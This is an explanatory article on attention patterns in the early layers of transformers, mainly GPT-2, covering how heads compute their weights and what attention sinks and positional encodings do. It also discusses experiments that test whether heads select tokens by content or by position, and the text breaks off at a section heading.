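# Attention patterns in the early layers of transformers, and whether they can be non-referential

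## How an attention head chooses where to look

Transformers are the neural networks behind almost all current large language models. A transformer takes in text cut into short pieces and predicts the next piece. To do this, it needs information from earlier in the text, which its attention heads move to the place where it makes the prediction. For every place in the text, a head computes a weight for that place and each one before it. These weights determine how much information the head takes from each place, and the full table of them is the head's attention pattern.

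In a transformer's early layers, roughly the first quarter of them, an attention head may give a word a large weight because of what the word is, because it comes just before the current word, or because the head must distribute all its weight among the words available. A large weight therefore may not show that the word was relevant to the model's output, though people often read it that way. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how a head computes its weights.

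### From text to vectors

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for much of this work, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Libertarian", which the model receives as "Liber" and "tarian".

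Each token has an embedding, a learned vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers. This vector starts a running total at the token's position, and every layer reads the total and adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this total the residual stream and treat it as a channel that carries information between layers. Whatever a layer adds remains available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative.

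A layer consists of an attention block and a feedforward block. The attention block has several parallel heads (12 in each of the 12 layers of the smallest GPT-2). The feedforward block and LayerNorm, a rescaling step before each block, transform the vector at each position separately, so only the heads move information between positions.

### One head, step by step

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the whole computation in one notation. Slightly simplified, it runs as follows. Let xᵢ be the residual stream at position i. The head has four learned matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. It multiplies the stream by the first two to get a query and a key for every position:

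qᵢ = xᵢ W_Q  and  kⱼ = xⱼ W_K

These vectors are short, often 64 or 128 numbers. The score between a position i and an earlier position j is the dot product of the query at i with the key at j, divided by the square root of their length d:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

The score is large when the two vectors are long and point in similar directions. Next comes the causal mask, which sets the score of every later position (j > i) to minus infinity, because a model that predicts the next token must not see it in advance. The softmax function then turns the remaining scores into weights:

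aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / [exp(sᵢ₁) + exp(sᵢ₂) + … + exp(sᵢᵢ)]

Finally the head computes a value vector for each position, vⱼ = xⱼ W_V, adds the values up in proportion to the weights, multiplies the sum by W_O and adds the result to the residual stream at position i:

outputᵢ = (aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + … + aᵢᵢvᵢ) W_O

The third token of a text can attend to the first token, the second and itself. If its scores for them are 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of those scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by the total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These weights form one row of the attention pattern, and the head's contribution at this position is 0.67v₁ + 0.24v₂ + 0.09v₃, passed through W_O.

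Only the differences between scores affect the weights, so scores of 7, 6 and 5 would give the same row as the example. Kamoda and colleagues therefore drop from GPT-2's formula the constant that it adds to every key, because this constant shifts all the scores in a row equally and has no effect on the weights. The exponential also makes the weights sensitive to the size of those differences. If the top score in the example were 10 instead of 2, the first token would receive more than 0.999 of the weight.

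### Choosing and carrying

A head uses W_Q and W_K only to compute the score and W_V and W_O only to compute the output, so Elhage and colleagues conclude that where a head takes information from is separable from what it takes. They call the product of W_Q and W_K the QK circuit, which determines the pattern, and the product of W_V and W_O the OV circuit, which determines what an attended position contributes. Two heads could have identical patterns even if one carries the identity of the token and the other carries only whether it is plural.

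The separation has a drawback, which Elhage and colleagues saw in the predictions of small models. A head can attend from "in" back to "keep" and make "mind" more likely, which is useful because "keep … in mind" is a common phrase. For the same reason, it is useful for a head to attend from "at" back to "keep" and make "bay" more likely. But a single head that does both must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because what it carries from "keep" is the same whichever word it attends from.

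"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes a way to hold attention patterns fixed. One runs the model on a text and records every head's pattern, then runs it again using the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones. In a model with only attention layers, and ignoring LayerNorm, the second run is a linear function of the tokens, because computing the patterns was the only nonlinear step.

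### Why every row sums to one

A head must attend to something whatever its scores are, even if no earlier token holds anything it could use. If all three scores in the example are −5, softmax gives each position a weight of one third, just as it would if they were all +5. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, note that scores are always finite in practice, so every position the mask allows gets a weight above zero.

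An attention head can still contribute nothing, because its output also depends on the value vectors at the positions it attends to. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) shows that a head with all its weight on one position has zero output only if the value vector there is zero. Tokens that collect weight regardless of their meaning, usually the first in the text, are called attention sinks.

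Making each row of attention weights sum to one is a design choice, and researchers have tried alternatives. Adding 1 to the denominator of the softmax lets a row sum to less than one. With three scores of −5, the total weight falls from 1 to about 0.02. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), this change cut the attention on the first token from 65% to 3.3%. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison between two versions of a one-layer model, trained on a task where the head should act only at a trigger token. The softmax version put nearly all its weight on the first position at every non-trigger token. The other version used ReLU attention, which turns negative scores into zeros and does not normalise. It did the task about as well with almost no weight on the first position. OpenAI's gpt-oss models instead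 give each head an extra learned score that belongs to no token and can absorb weight, as *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) describes.

GPT-2 and most other models in this literature use the plain softmax, which makes each attention weight a share of a fixed total. A weight of 0.67 therefore means that one position scored higher than the others, but it doesn't show whether any of them held much useful information.

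### How position enters the scores

In the formulas so far, only the mask depends on word order. Barbero and colleagues prove that a head without any position encoding cannot learn to always attend to the previous token. It fails when a text repeats a single token, because all the keys are then identical, so all the scores in a row are equal and the weights spread evenly.

GPT-2 solves the problem with learned position vectors. As *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) sets out, the model has one trainable vector pᵢ for each position and adds it to the token's embedding eᵢ before the first layer, so that xᵢ = eᵢ + pᵢ. Put this sum into the score, and the product expands into four terms:

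(eᵢ + pᵢ) W (eⱼ + pⱼ)ᵀ = eᵢWeⱼᵀ + pᵢWpⱼᵀ + pᵢWeⱼᵀ + eᵢWpⱼᵀ

W is the QK circuit. One term compares token with token, one compares position with position, and two compare a token with a position. Kamoda and colleagues add two more terms, which come from a constant in GPT-2's queries. One depends only on the attended token and the other only on the attended position. LayerNorm rescales all six terms. We can therefore calculate how much of a score in GPT-2's first layer comes from content and how much from position.

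Later models mostly use rotary encoding instead, a shift that *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) traces. *Of All StrIPEs* (2025) lists GPT-NeoX, Gemma, LLaMA and PaLM among the models that use it, and EleutherAI built its Pythia models on the GPT-NeoX design. Rotary encoding acts inside each head in every layer and adds nothing to the residual stream. The head splits its queries and keys into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Position then affects the dot product of a query at position i and a key at position j only through the difference between their angles, and hence through the distance i − j.

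Each pair turns at its own speed, which in the standard version ranges from 1 radian per token down to about 1/10,000 of a radian. If the fastest pair's query and key arrows start out identical, with length 1, their score is 1 at distance zero, 0.54 at distance one, −0.42 at distance two and −0.99 at distance three. For the slowest pair, the score is still above 0.9999 at a distance of 100 tokens. Fast pairs are therefore useful for singling out a distance, and slow pairs for comparing content regardless of distance. Turning the fast pair's query arrow back by one step moves the peak from the current token to the one before it. Barbero and colleagues found a head with this kind of pattern in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B.

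One fast pair would not be enough to pick out a single distance, since an arrow that turns 1 radian per token comes almost full circle after six tokens, and the score peaks again. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how several pairs together solve this problem. When a head's queries and keys barely differ from token to token, its score is a sum of cosines that vary with distance at different speeds, and it peaks at the distance where they line up.

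The causal mask also provides position information. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) point to the softmax denominator, which has one term at the first position and a hundred at the hundredth. The first token can attend only to itself, so its weight is always 1. If all scores are equal, each weight is 0.5 at the second position and 0.01 at the hundredth. The effect fades quickly, and they measured only a small trace of absolute position beyond the first 25 tokens.

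The mask also affects the scores, but only from the second layer on. *Behind RoPE* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives this for a transformer with no trained parameters and no position encoding. After the first layer, the vector at each position is a mixture of everything up to that point, so the vectors differ by position. In the second layer, nearer keys get higher scores. In Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B, which all use rotary encoding, the paper found that the mask distorted scores by up to about 1 in either direction, where typical scores run from −10 to 10.

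*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* seems to find the reverse, that the mask favours early positions, but the two results concern different quantities. Kim and colleagues describe the scores within a layer, while the bias towards early positions builds up over many layers, because later layers attend to representations of early tokens that already include context.

### Why the first layer is a special case

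In a model with rotary encoding, the first layer receives only the token embeddings, so its attention scores can depend only on the query token, the key token and the distance between them. "Bank" has the same first-layer key in a text about rivers as in a text about money. A first-layer score can't reflect that a word is the subject of its sentence, or that it followed some other word. The rest of the text affects the attention weight only through the softmax denominator. In GPT-2, the scores can also depend on the tokens' absolute positions.

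This makes the first layer unusually easy to inspect. Ignoring position, one can fully describe how a first-layer head chooses where to look in a table with the vocabulary along both sides. Elhage and colleagues estimate that this table has about 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. That is too many for a person to read, but a program can find the largest ones.

From the second layer on, queries and keys also depend on the outputs of earlier heads. If a first-layer head copies information about each token to the next position, a second-layer head can match its query against that information and so find a position by the token before it rather than the token at it. Induction heads, which continue a sequence that has already occurred in the text, work this way. In the second layer and beyond, a large attention weight on a position may therefore have little to do with the token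 there, which can mislead anyone reading attention patterns.

### How researchers study heads

The simplest method is to look at the attention patterns, for one text or averaged over many. Elhage and colleagues multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position. The result measures how large a vector the head moves from there, so positions whose value vectors are close to zero count for less.

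Reading the weights directly means analysing the learned matrices without running the model on any text, as Kamoda and colleagues do with their six terms. This covers all possible inputs at once, but it works best in the first layer, where the inputs form a known list. The six-term split also relies on GPT-2's learned position vectors.

Ablation means removing a component, or replacing its output with something uninformative, and measuring what changes. Ruscio and colleagues removed the causal mask from trained models and attributed between 49% and 80% of the absolute-position signal at the first five positions to the mask, depending on the model. They treat this split as approximate because a model without its mask computes on vectors that never occurred in training.

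In patching, a more selective intervention, researchers run the model on two texts that differ in one respect, copy an internal vector from one run into the other, and check whether the prediction changes accordingly. Path patching restricts the copy to a single route between two components. The result holds for the texts and components the researchers chose. Kamoda and colleagues analyzed the weights instead, partly to avoid making that choice.

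## What would make attention referential or non-referential

Neither "referential" nor "non-referential" has an agreed technical meaning for attention, but researchers have made similar distinctions using other terms. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, divide GPT-2's heads into content-dependent and position-based ones, and *TinyStories* (2023) separates semantic from distance-based attention in a one-layer model. For translation models, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) classes a head as positional if its largest weight falls at the same relative position at least 90% of the time. These distinctions concern where the weight goes. A head can put a large weight on a token that contributes almost nothing to the head's output, so a definition of referential attention also needs a condition on how much the token contributes.

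Attention to a position is referential if it passes two tests. It passes the selection test if the weight on the position changes when the content there changes but the position stays the same. It passes the transmission test if the head carries information from that position that later layers use. Attention that fails either test is non-referential.

Linguists use "referential" more narrowly. In "Anna lost her keys", the pronoun "her" refers to Anna, and "Anna" is its antecedent. Research on pronouns in language models follows this usage. For example, *Mention Attention for Pronoun Translation* (2024) cites *Probing for referential information in language models* (Sorodoc, Gulordava and Boleda, 2020). A head that attends from "her" to "Anna" and carries over the information about whose keys they are could be referential in both senses. A head that attends from a closing bracket to its opening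 bracket can also pass both tests, but linguists wouldn't say that one bracket refers to the other.

The narrow sense would nearly rule out referential attention in the first layer before any experiment, because scores there can't reflect the structure of a sentence. In "Anna told Maria that she had won", a first-layer head can favour names over other words, or near names over far ones, but it can't determine which woman "she" refers to. It is still an open question whether such a head selects tokens by their content at all, and experiments can answer it.

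### Testing selection

The basic experiment replaces the token at one position, leaves the rest of the text alone and compares the weights before and after. Softmax complicates the comparison because every weight in a row depends on all the scores in that row. In the earlier example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 gave the first token a weight of 0.67. If a new word in second place raises the second score from 1 to 3, the first token's weight falls to 0.26, even though its score is still 2. Comparing scores is therefore safer, as is comparing the ratio of two weights, which depends only on their two scores. From the second layer on, a new token also alters the vectors at later positions, including the query. A researcher then has to patch the key at the one position and keep everything else fixed.

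In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) tested whether the opening tokens of a text matter for their meaning or their position. They had Llama-2-13B predict a long book while keeping only 1,024 earlier tokens in memory, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts better. Perplexity was 5,158 when they kept only the most recent tokens, and 5.40 when they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. When they replaced those first four tokens with line breaks, perplexity was 5.60, and the model still gave the line breaks a lot of attention. They concluded that the position of these tokens matters more than their meaning.

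However, a line break is not a neutral replacement. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied extremely large values in the residual stream that cause attention to concentrate on the tokens that have them. In Llama-2-7B, these values appear at the starting token and at the first period or line break. Xiao and colleagues may therefore have swapped in a token that attracts attention even when it isn't at the start. Using ordinary words as replacements would make the test stronger.

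### Testing transmission

A simple way to check whether a head is inactive is to measure the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 ways of spotting inactive heads in 14 models. They set the outputs of the suspected heads to zero and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. On average, they could disable more than 12% of heads and keep accuracy within 1% of the original. In 8 of the 14 models, the best sign of inactivity was a short output relative to the other heads in the layer. Looking only for heads with a large weight on the first token missed more than 7% of inactive heads on average. This rule overlooks heads that spread their weight over several tokens whose value vectors are all close to zero.

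A head's output vector can be long without carrying information about the text, because it may be the same for every text. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes an analysis that split attention output into the part from heavily attended tokens and the part from all others. The part from the heavily attended tokens was nearly identical at every position, so it worked as a constant. Setting a constant to zero can damage a model even if the constant holds no information about the text.

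A better test replaces the value vector with one from the same position in a different text. If the predictions stay about the same after this swap but change when the vector is set to zero, the head supplies a constant. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* reports a similar experiment on vision transformers. For one group of sinks, removing their contribution changed the model's final representation of the image, but another sink's value vector worked much better as a replacement than an ordinary token's.

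### Four cases

Crossing the two tests gives four cases, and only the top left one is referential.

| | Head reads the position | Head barely reads the position |
|---|---|---|
| **Weight follows content** | A word fragment attends to an earlier copy of the whole word | A sink forms at an uninformative token in mid-text |
| **Weight follows place** | A previous-token head | A typical sink on the first token |

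Elhage and colleagues found a clear example, in one-layer models, of attention that depends on a token's content and affects the prediction. Their tokenizer has a single token for "Ralph" with a space in front, but splits the name into "R" and "alph" without the space. Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier whole "Ralph" and make "alph" more likely as the next token. If this account is right, replacing the earlier "Ralph" with "Simon" should lower the attention weight on that position and make "alph" less likely. If the weight stayed the same, the head would be attending by position. If the weight fell but the prediction did not change, there would be no evidence that the model used the head's output.

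A head can select tokens by position and still copy information that later heads use. Vig and Belinkov show a head in the fifth layer of GPT-2 small that attends to the previous token almost regardless of the text. It also matched grammar better than any other head in the model, with 42% of its attention linking words in a direct grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object. This is because neighbouring words in their texts are related this way 42% of the time. A match with grammar is therefore weak evidence that a head selects words by their content. Later heads, such as induction heads, depend on the information that previous-token heads copy. Evidence against selection by position would be attention weights that shift when the previous word changes, and evidence against use would be later heads that work as well without the copied information.

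Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, found sinks far from the start of the text. In DeepSeek-14B, tokens at positions such as 1,120 and 2,768 looked ordinary until layer 22. The feedforward block there then gave them a vector pointing in nearly the same direction as the first token's, and they started to collect attention. These tokens carry little meaning and can occur anywhere, so the weight depends on the content of their vectors rather than their position. Their value vectors are shorter than average, which suggests that heads take little information from them. The paper leaves open how these sinks affect the generated text. If swapping their value vectors changed the model's predictions, they would count as tokens that heads read.

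An attention sink on the first token may depend on the token's position and pass on little of its content. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that value vectors for these sinks are much shorter than those of other tokens, though not zero. It is harder to show that position alone attracts the attention, because many models see the same start marker at the beginning of every training text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that a model trained this way loses its sink when the marker is missing, while a model trained without the marker forms a slightly weaker sink on whatever token comes first.

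*House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) separated the two explanations by moving the marker. In Mistral-7B, when the text had no marker, the sink was at the first period, not the first token. When the marker came first, the sink moved to it. When the marker came after the first period, both became sinks. In Llama-2, the sink was at the first position regardless of the marker. By the selection test, Llama-2's sink depends on position, while Mistral-7B's depends at least partly on content.

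### Attention that spreads evenly

Some heads do not single out any token. Vig and Belinkov show one in GPT-2's first layer that spreads its attention roughly evenly over all previous tokens. *contextual attention heads in the first layer of gpt 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts six of that layer's twelve heads in a group whose attention weights fade gradually over about 50 tokens.

If a head attends evenly to 100 tokens, each gets a weight of 0.01, and the head's output is the average of their value vectors. This average can give later layers a rough indication of the kind of text. Replacing one token changes the average by only a hundredth of the difference between the old and new value vectors. The head therefore fails the selection test but can pass the transmission test for the text as a whole. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose not to treat very even attention as a sign of inactivity,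 because it is common in early layers and early layers tend to matter.

Uniform attention averages over positions, which makes it a poor way to look up one particular item. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) proves this for a task in which the model must return the stored value for a given query. One content-dependent head can solve a task of size m with a residual stream of width m + 2. With uniform attention, the required width grows exponentially with m.

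To show that a head spreads its attention evenly, a researcher has to test it on texts that might break the pattern. One of the six GPT-2 heads attends fairly evenly unless the current token also occurs earlier in the text, in which case the head attends more to that earlier copy.

### A worked example

One can also look for selection by comparing a head's patterns on many texts. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, use this approach to find heads whose weights they can fix in advance. Their score for a head is the variance of its attention pattern:

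s = Σₙ ‖A⁽ⁿ⁾ − Ā‖² / [(N − 1)T²]

N is the number of texts, T is the number of tokens in each, A⁽ⁿ⁾ is the pattern on text n, and Ā is the average pattern. The double bars mean squaring the difference in each entry and adding up the squares.

Take two four-token texts, "tea or iced tea" and "iced tea or tea". Both end in "tea", but the earlier "tea" is in first place in one and in second place in the other. Suppose a previous-token head and a duplicate-token head give these weights from the last token:

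| Head | "tea or iced tea" | "iced tea or tea" |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 |
| Duplicate-token | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 |

No word repeats before the last token, so we assume each head's first three rows are the same for both texts. The previous-token head then has a variance of zero. The duplicate-token head's average last row is 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1. Each text's last row differs from this average by 0.3 in two places, so the squared differences add up to 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 per text and 0.36 in total. With N = 2 and T = 4, the score is 0.36 / 16 = 0.0225.

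Suppose a third head puts 0.90 of its weight on the current token, 0.08 on the earlier "tea" and 0.01 on each of the other two words. It favours the repeated word by eight to one, slightly more than the duplicate-token head does. But its variance is only about 0.0003, about 73 times lower, because the weights that change are small. Li and colleagues note that their score depends on how concentrated a head's attention is and doesn't measure how much the head matters to the model.

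Vig and Belinkov avoided variance because it was very low for many content-sensitive heads. They instead sum absolute differences and divide by twice the total weight. On the full patterns in this example, their formula gives 0.075 for the duplicate-token head and about 0.009 for the third head, a ratio of less than nine to one.

Neither formula includes the value vectors. If the value vector for "tea" were zero, the duplicate-token head would still score 0.0225 but carry nothing from the repeated word.

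### Hard cases

High variance doesn't prove selection by content either. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) trained a one-layer model on sequences in which each of three trigger characters is followed by a copy of the character before it. The model's head attends to the previous character at a trigger and to the start token everywhere else. Its pattern varies between texts with the positions of the triggers, so its variance can be high. But the current character determines where the weight goes, and the task doesn't require the weight to depend on which character is copied. The selection test would show this, because it replaces the attended character.

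The same head can also pass a test on one text and fail it on another. Guo and colleagues found a head in the middle layers of Llama 2-7B that contributes to the output on code from GitHub but does almost nothing on Wikipedia articles. An induction head can switch within a single text, because it attends to the first token whenever the current token hasn't appeared earlier. "Referential" therefore describes what a head does at a particular point in a text.

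At most, we can say what proportion of a whole head's attention is referential. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B into operations such as attending to the previous token or to an earlier copy of the current one. Excluding attention to sinks, less than a quarter of the median head's attention went to its main operation.

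Content can also come from somewhere other than the token at the attended position. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) traced heads, in a model that processes images and text, that fetch a pointer earlier heads stored at another word's position. For the selection test, content therefore has to mean the whole vector at a position, including anything earlier layers added. This complication arises only after the first layer.

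## The view that early heads follow position more than content

On this view, early attention heads weight tokens mainly by their distance from the current token. One head puts most of its weight on the previous token, another spreads its weight over the last few dozen, and both patterns change little between different kinds of text. The words shift the weights somewhat, but distance alone would predict most of the weight a token gets. The best evidence comes from GPT-2 small, because its separate position vectors let researchers measure and alter the effect of position.

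### Early measurements on GPT-2

Vig and Belinkov applied the measure of variation described earlier to GPT-2 small, using 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia. A head that attended to the same positions in every sentence would score 0, and the maximum score was 1. They used only the first ten tokens of each sentence to have enough data at each position.

They also excluded attention to the first token, which received 57% of all attention on average and over 97% in some heads. They regarded this attention as a default for when a head has no relevant token to attend to. Heads in the initial layers gave the first token little attention, so excluding it affected them less than later heads.

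Many heads in the initial layers scored low, which suggests that they follow position. The previous-token head in the fifth layer had the lowest score in the model, 0.004. Two heads in the first layer also looked positional. One attended mainly to the current token, and the other was the evenly spread head mentioned earlier. Only 4% and 10% of their attention linked words in a direct grammatical relation. Vig and Belinkov suggested that heads like these could explain why attention in the initial layers matches grammar poorly.

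The same study has evidence against a strict version of the view. The five heads that gave determiners, such as "the" and "a", the largest share of their attention were all in the first four layers. A head that ignored content would attend to determiners roughly in proportion to their frequency in the text. The ten-token limit is also a weakness, because over ten tokens a head whose weights fade over 50 tokens looks much like one that attends evenly to everything. A variability score also doesn't show how much position and content each contributed to the attention weights, since it describes only the finished weights.

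### Splitting a weight into two factors

For GPT-2's first layer, one can separate the two contributions almost exactly. Alex Gibson, who writes about GPT-2 on LessWrong, does this in a 2025 post, *Positional kernels of attention heads*. With the current token held fixed, the score for an earlier token is the sum of a part that depends on its position and a part that depends on what it is. Softmax takes the exponential of this sum, and the exponential of a sum is a product. Each weight is therefore a positional factor p times a content factor c, divided by the total for the row:

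aᵢⱼ = pⱼcⱼ / (p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pᵢcᵢ)

The positional factors, scaled to sum to one, are the head's positional pattern, which Gibson calls its positional kernel. If every token in the text were identical, the content factors would cancel and the weights would equal this pattern.

Suppose that a head chooses among three tokens and its positional pattern favours the most recent one:

| | First token | Second token | Third token |
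|---|---|---|---|
| Positional factor | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Content factor | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Product | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Weight | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.32 |

The products add up to 1.9, and dividing each by this total gives the weights. By position alone, the third token would get twice the weight of the second. With content included, the second token gets twice the weight of the third. A content factor of 2 would have made the two weights equal. A factor of 4 corresponds to a difference of only about 1.4 in the score.

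If all three tokens had a content factor of 4, the weights would go back to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. A head therefore follows position when the tokens it can attend to have similar content factors, however large those factors are.

LayerNorm makes the split inexact. It rescales the sum of the token vector and the position vector according to the size of that sum, so the effect of a position depends slightly on which token is there. Gibson replaced the real keys with approximate ones that split exactly, and the resulting pattern typically differed from the true one by about 5% of the attention. The approximation may work partly because GPT-2's position vectors vary only moderately in length after the first 100 positions, as Gibson shows in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere* (2025). The rescaling then depends little on a token's position.

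### The twelve heads of the first layer

The positional patterns in GPT-2's first layer depend only weakly on the current token, and many of them simply move along with it. This makes it reasonable to speak of one pattern per head. Numbering the heads from 0 to 11, Gibson's analysis gives these groups:

| Heads | Positional pattern | Effect of content |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 7 | Mostly the last five tokens | Strong; the heads pick out familiar word sequences |
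| 0, 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | Fades over about 50 tokens | Mostly weak |
| 1 | Fades slowly | Very strong; nearby copies of the current token |
| 5 | Nearly even | Very strong; copies anywhere in the text |
| 11 | Nearly even | Unclear |

The view best fits the six heads in the second row, which Gibson calls contextual heads. Even among these, head 6 gives more weight to keywords, head 8 gives more to common words such as "the", and head 10 favours copies of the current token. The view fails for heads 1 and 5, which are duplicate-token heads. It partly fits heads 3, 4 and 7, which seem to take part in detokenization. Position limits them to a short stretch of text, but content strongly affects where they attend within it.

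### Averaging over fifty tokens

A contextual head computes something close to a running average of the recent text. The denominator in the formula above depends on every token in the row, so one unusual word could change the weights of all the others, but it changes them little when the positional pattern is broad. If we treat the tokens as random draws from some kind of text, the variance of the denominator is the variance of the content factors times the sum of the squared positional factors. This sum is 0.02 for a head that attends evenly to 50 tokens and 0.2 for one that attends evenly to five, so the broad head's denominator has a tenth of the variance.

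Because the denominator is nearly constant, each token contributes a fixed vector, scaled down with distance, whatever the other tokens are. The head's output is a weighted sum of these vectors over the last 50 or so positions, with little information about the order of the tokens. Since the six heads have similar positional patterns, one can add their outputs and treat the heads as a single unit.

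Gibson tested this account by using it to predict what neurons in the first feedforward block respond to. A neuron here is one of the 3,072 units the block computes at each position. Gibson fixed the current token as "the", took typical denominators from one ordinary text, and calculated from the weights alone how strongly each word in the vocabulary pushes each neuron up or down. About 100 neurons had at least one word with a contribution above Gibson's chosen threshold of 5. Most of these neurons responded to a recognisable topic, language or sentiment.

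One neuron, for example, separates British from American English. "Favour", "Labour" and "whilst" raise its activity, while "color", "gotten" and "folks" lower it. For another neuron, which responds to religious texts, the prediction followed the overall course of the real activity but was off by about 0.5 at individual words. The approximation is also worse for heads 6 and 8, whose denominators vary with the density of keywords.

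Beyond the first layer, attention can't be split exactly into content and position, because the vectors already mix the two. Gibson estimated positional patterns there by averaging the keys at each position over about 500 texts, assuming that the content averages out to the same thing everywhere. In GPT-2 small, the second layer had many broad heads that acted almost like fixed positional patterns, and the third and fourth layers had many local ones. Vig and Belinkov similarly found that many heads in the first two layers spread their attention widely, and that attention covered the shortest distances in the third to fifth layers.

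### Blurring the position vectors

If early heads rely on position, damaging GPT-2's position vectors should change where those heads attend. An experiment published on LessWrong in August 2023 damaged these vectors in GPT-2 small. The model has 1,024 of them, which lie along a spiral, as *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* describes. The experiment averaged them in blocks of ten, so the model could no longer use them to tell apart the ten neighbouring positions in each block.

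GPT-2's predictions barely changed. When prompted to repeat "apple orange", it still gave "apple" or a variant of it more than 99% probability as the first word, and it handled "orange apple" equally well. Its performance began to break down only with blocks of 50 to 100 positions.

The main previous-token heads, one each in the third, fourth and fifth layers, also kept their attention patterns. This is surprising, because a head that attends to the previous token should need information about that token's exact position. But in the first layer, the change did affect heads 4 and 7, two of the three heads with a local positional pattern. These two heads have no other source of information about the order of neighbouring tokens.

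Most of the other first-layer heads looked much the same as before, but the contextual heads show how they could still be using position. An attention pattern that fades over 50 tokens hardly changes when the positions become uncertain by a few tokens. The experiment removed fine distinctions between neighbours but kept the rough location, which is all that a broad head needs.

The third-, fourth- and fifth-layer heads survived because the causal mask also supplies position information. Because of the mask, each position's vector after the first layer is a mixture of everything up to that point. Neighbouring positions have nearly the same mixture, so the vectors change gradually along the text, and later heads can use this change to tell positions apart. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) reports that nearby positions have similar vectors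 even in models without position vectors, including untrained ones.

Two further tests support this explanation for GPT-2. The first left the position vectors intact but blocked attention to the preceding token at every fifth position, in the first four layers only. This disrupted the pattern of the previous-token head in the fifth layer. The second gave GPT-2 a single word repeated 1,024 times, so that any difference between positions had to come from position itself. After the first layer, these differences formed a spiral clearly distinct from that of the original position vectors.

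### How GPT-2 finds the previous token

The previous-token head in the third layer gives higher scores to later positions in the text. The causal mask removes every token after the current one, so the current token would then score highest, but the head also gives a lower score to any token that matches the current one. This leaves the previous token with the highest score.

If five tokens have scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, subtracting 3 from the last because it matches itself changes the scores to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2. Softmax then gives the fourth token a weight of 0.59, the third 0.22, and the others 0.08 or less.

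This method has a flaw that shows up in GPT-2. In a phrase such as "had had", the previous token also matches the current one and loses 3 points. The scores in the example would then be 1, 2, 3, 1 and 2, and the third token would get the largest weight. The head therefore finds a position partly by comparing content. This rarely matters in ordinary text, but the previous token's weight would change a lot if a researcher applied the selection test by replacing that token with a copy of the current one.

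The fifth-layer head attends to the previous token much more precisely. The second most attended distance receives about a third as much weight as the previous token in the third-layer head, but only about a hundredth as much in the fifth-layer head. The later head seems to combine signals from at least six noisier heads in the second to fourth layers. Blurring the accumulated position information just before the third layer ruined the third-layer head's pattern. Blurring it just before the fifth layer did little harm to the fifth-layer head, because earlier heads had already marked which token came before which.

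First-layer heads can't use the drift the mask creates, since no earlier layer has produced it. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* examines what they do instead in a small two-layer, attention-only model. One first-layer head put essentially all its weight on the previous token when given only position vectors, and all its weight on the start-of-text marker when given only token vectors. When given both, it split most of its weight between these two places and gave about 0.07 to each neighbour of the previous token.

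With only position vectors as input, another head in the same layer gave 0.59 of its attention to the token two places back, 0.28 to the previous token and about 0.10 to the one three places back. Adding the token vectors flattened this into something like a weighted average of the last five tokens. Position determines the basic shape in both heads. But these figures are averages over random tokens, so a preference for particular words would mostly cancel out.

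### What a positional head carries

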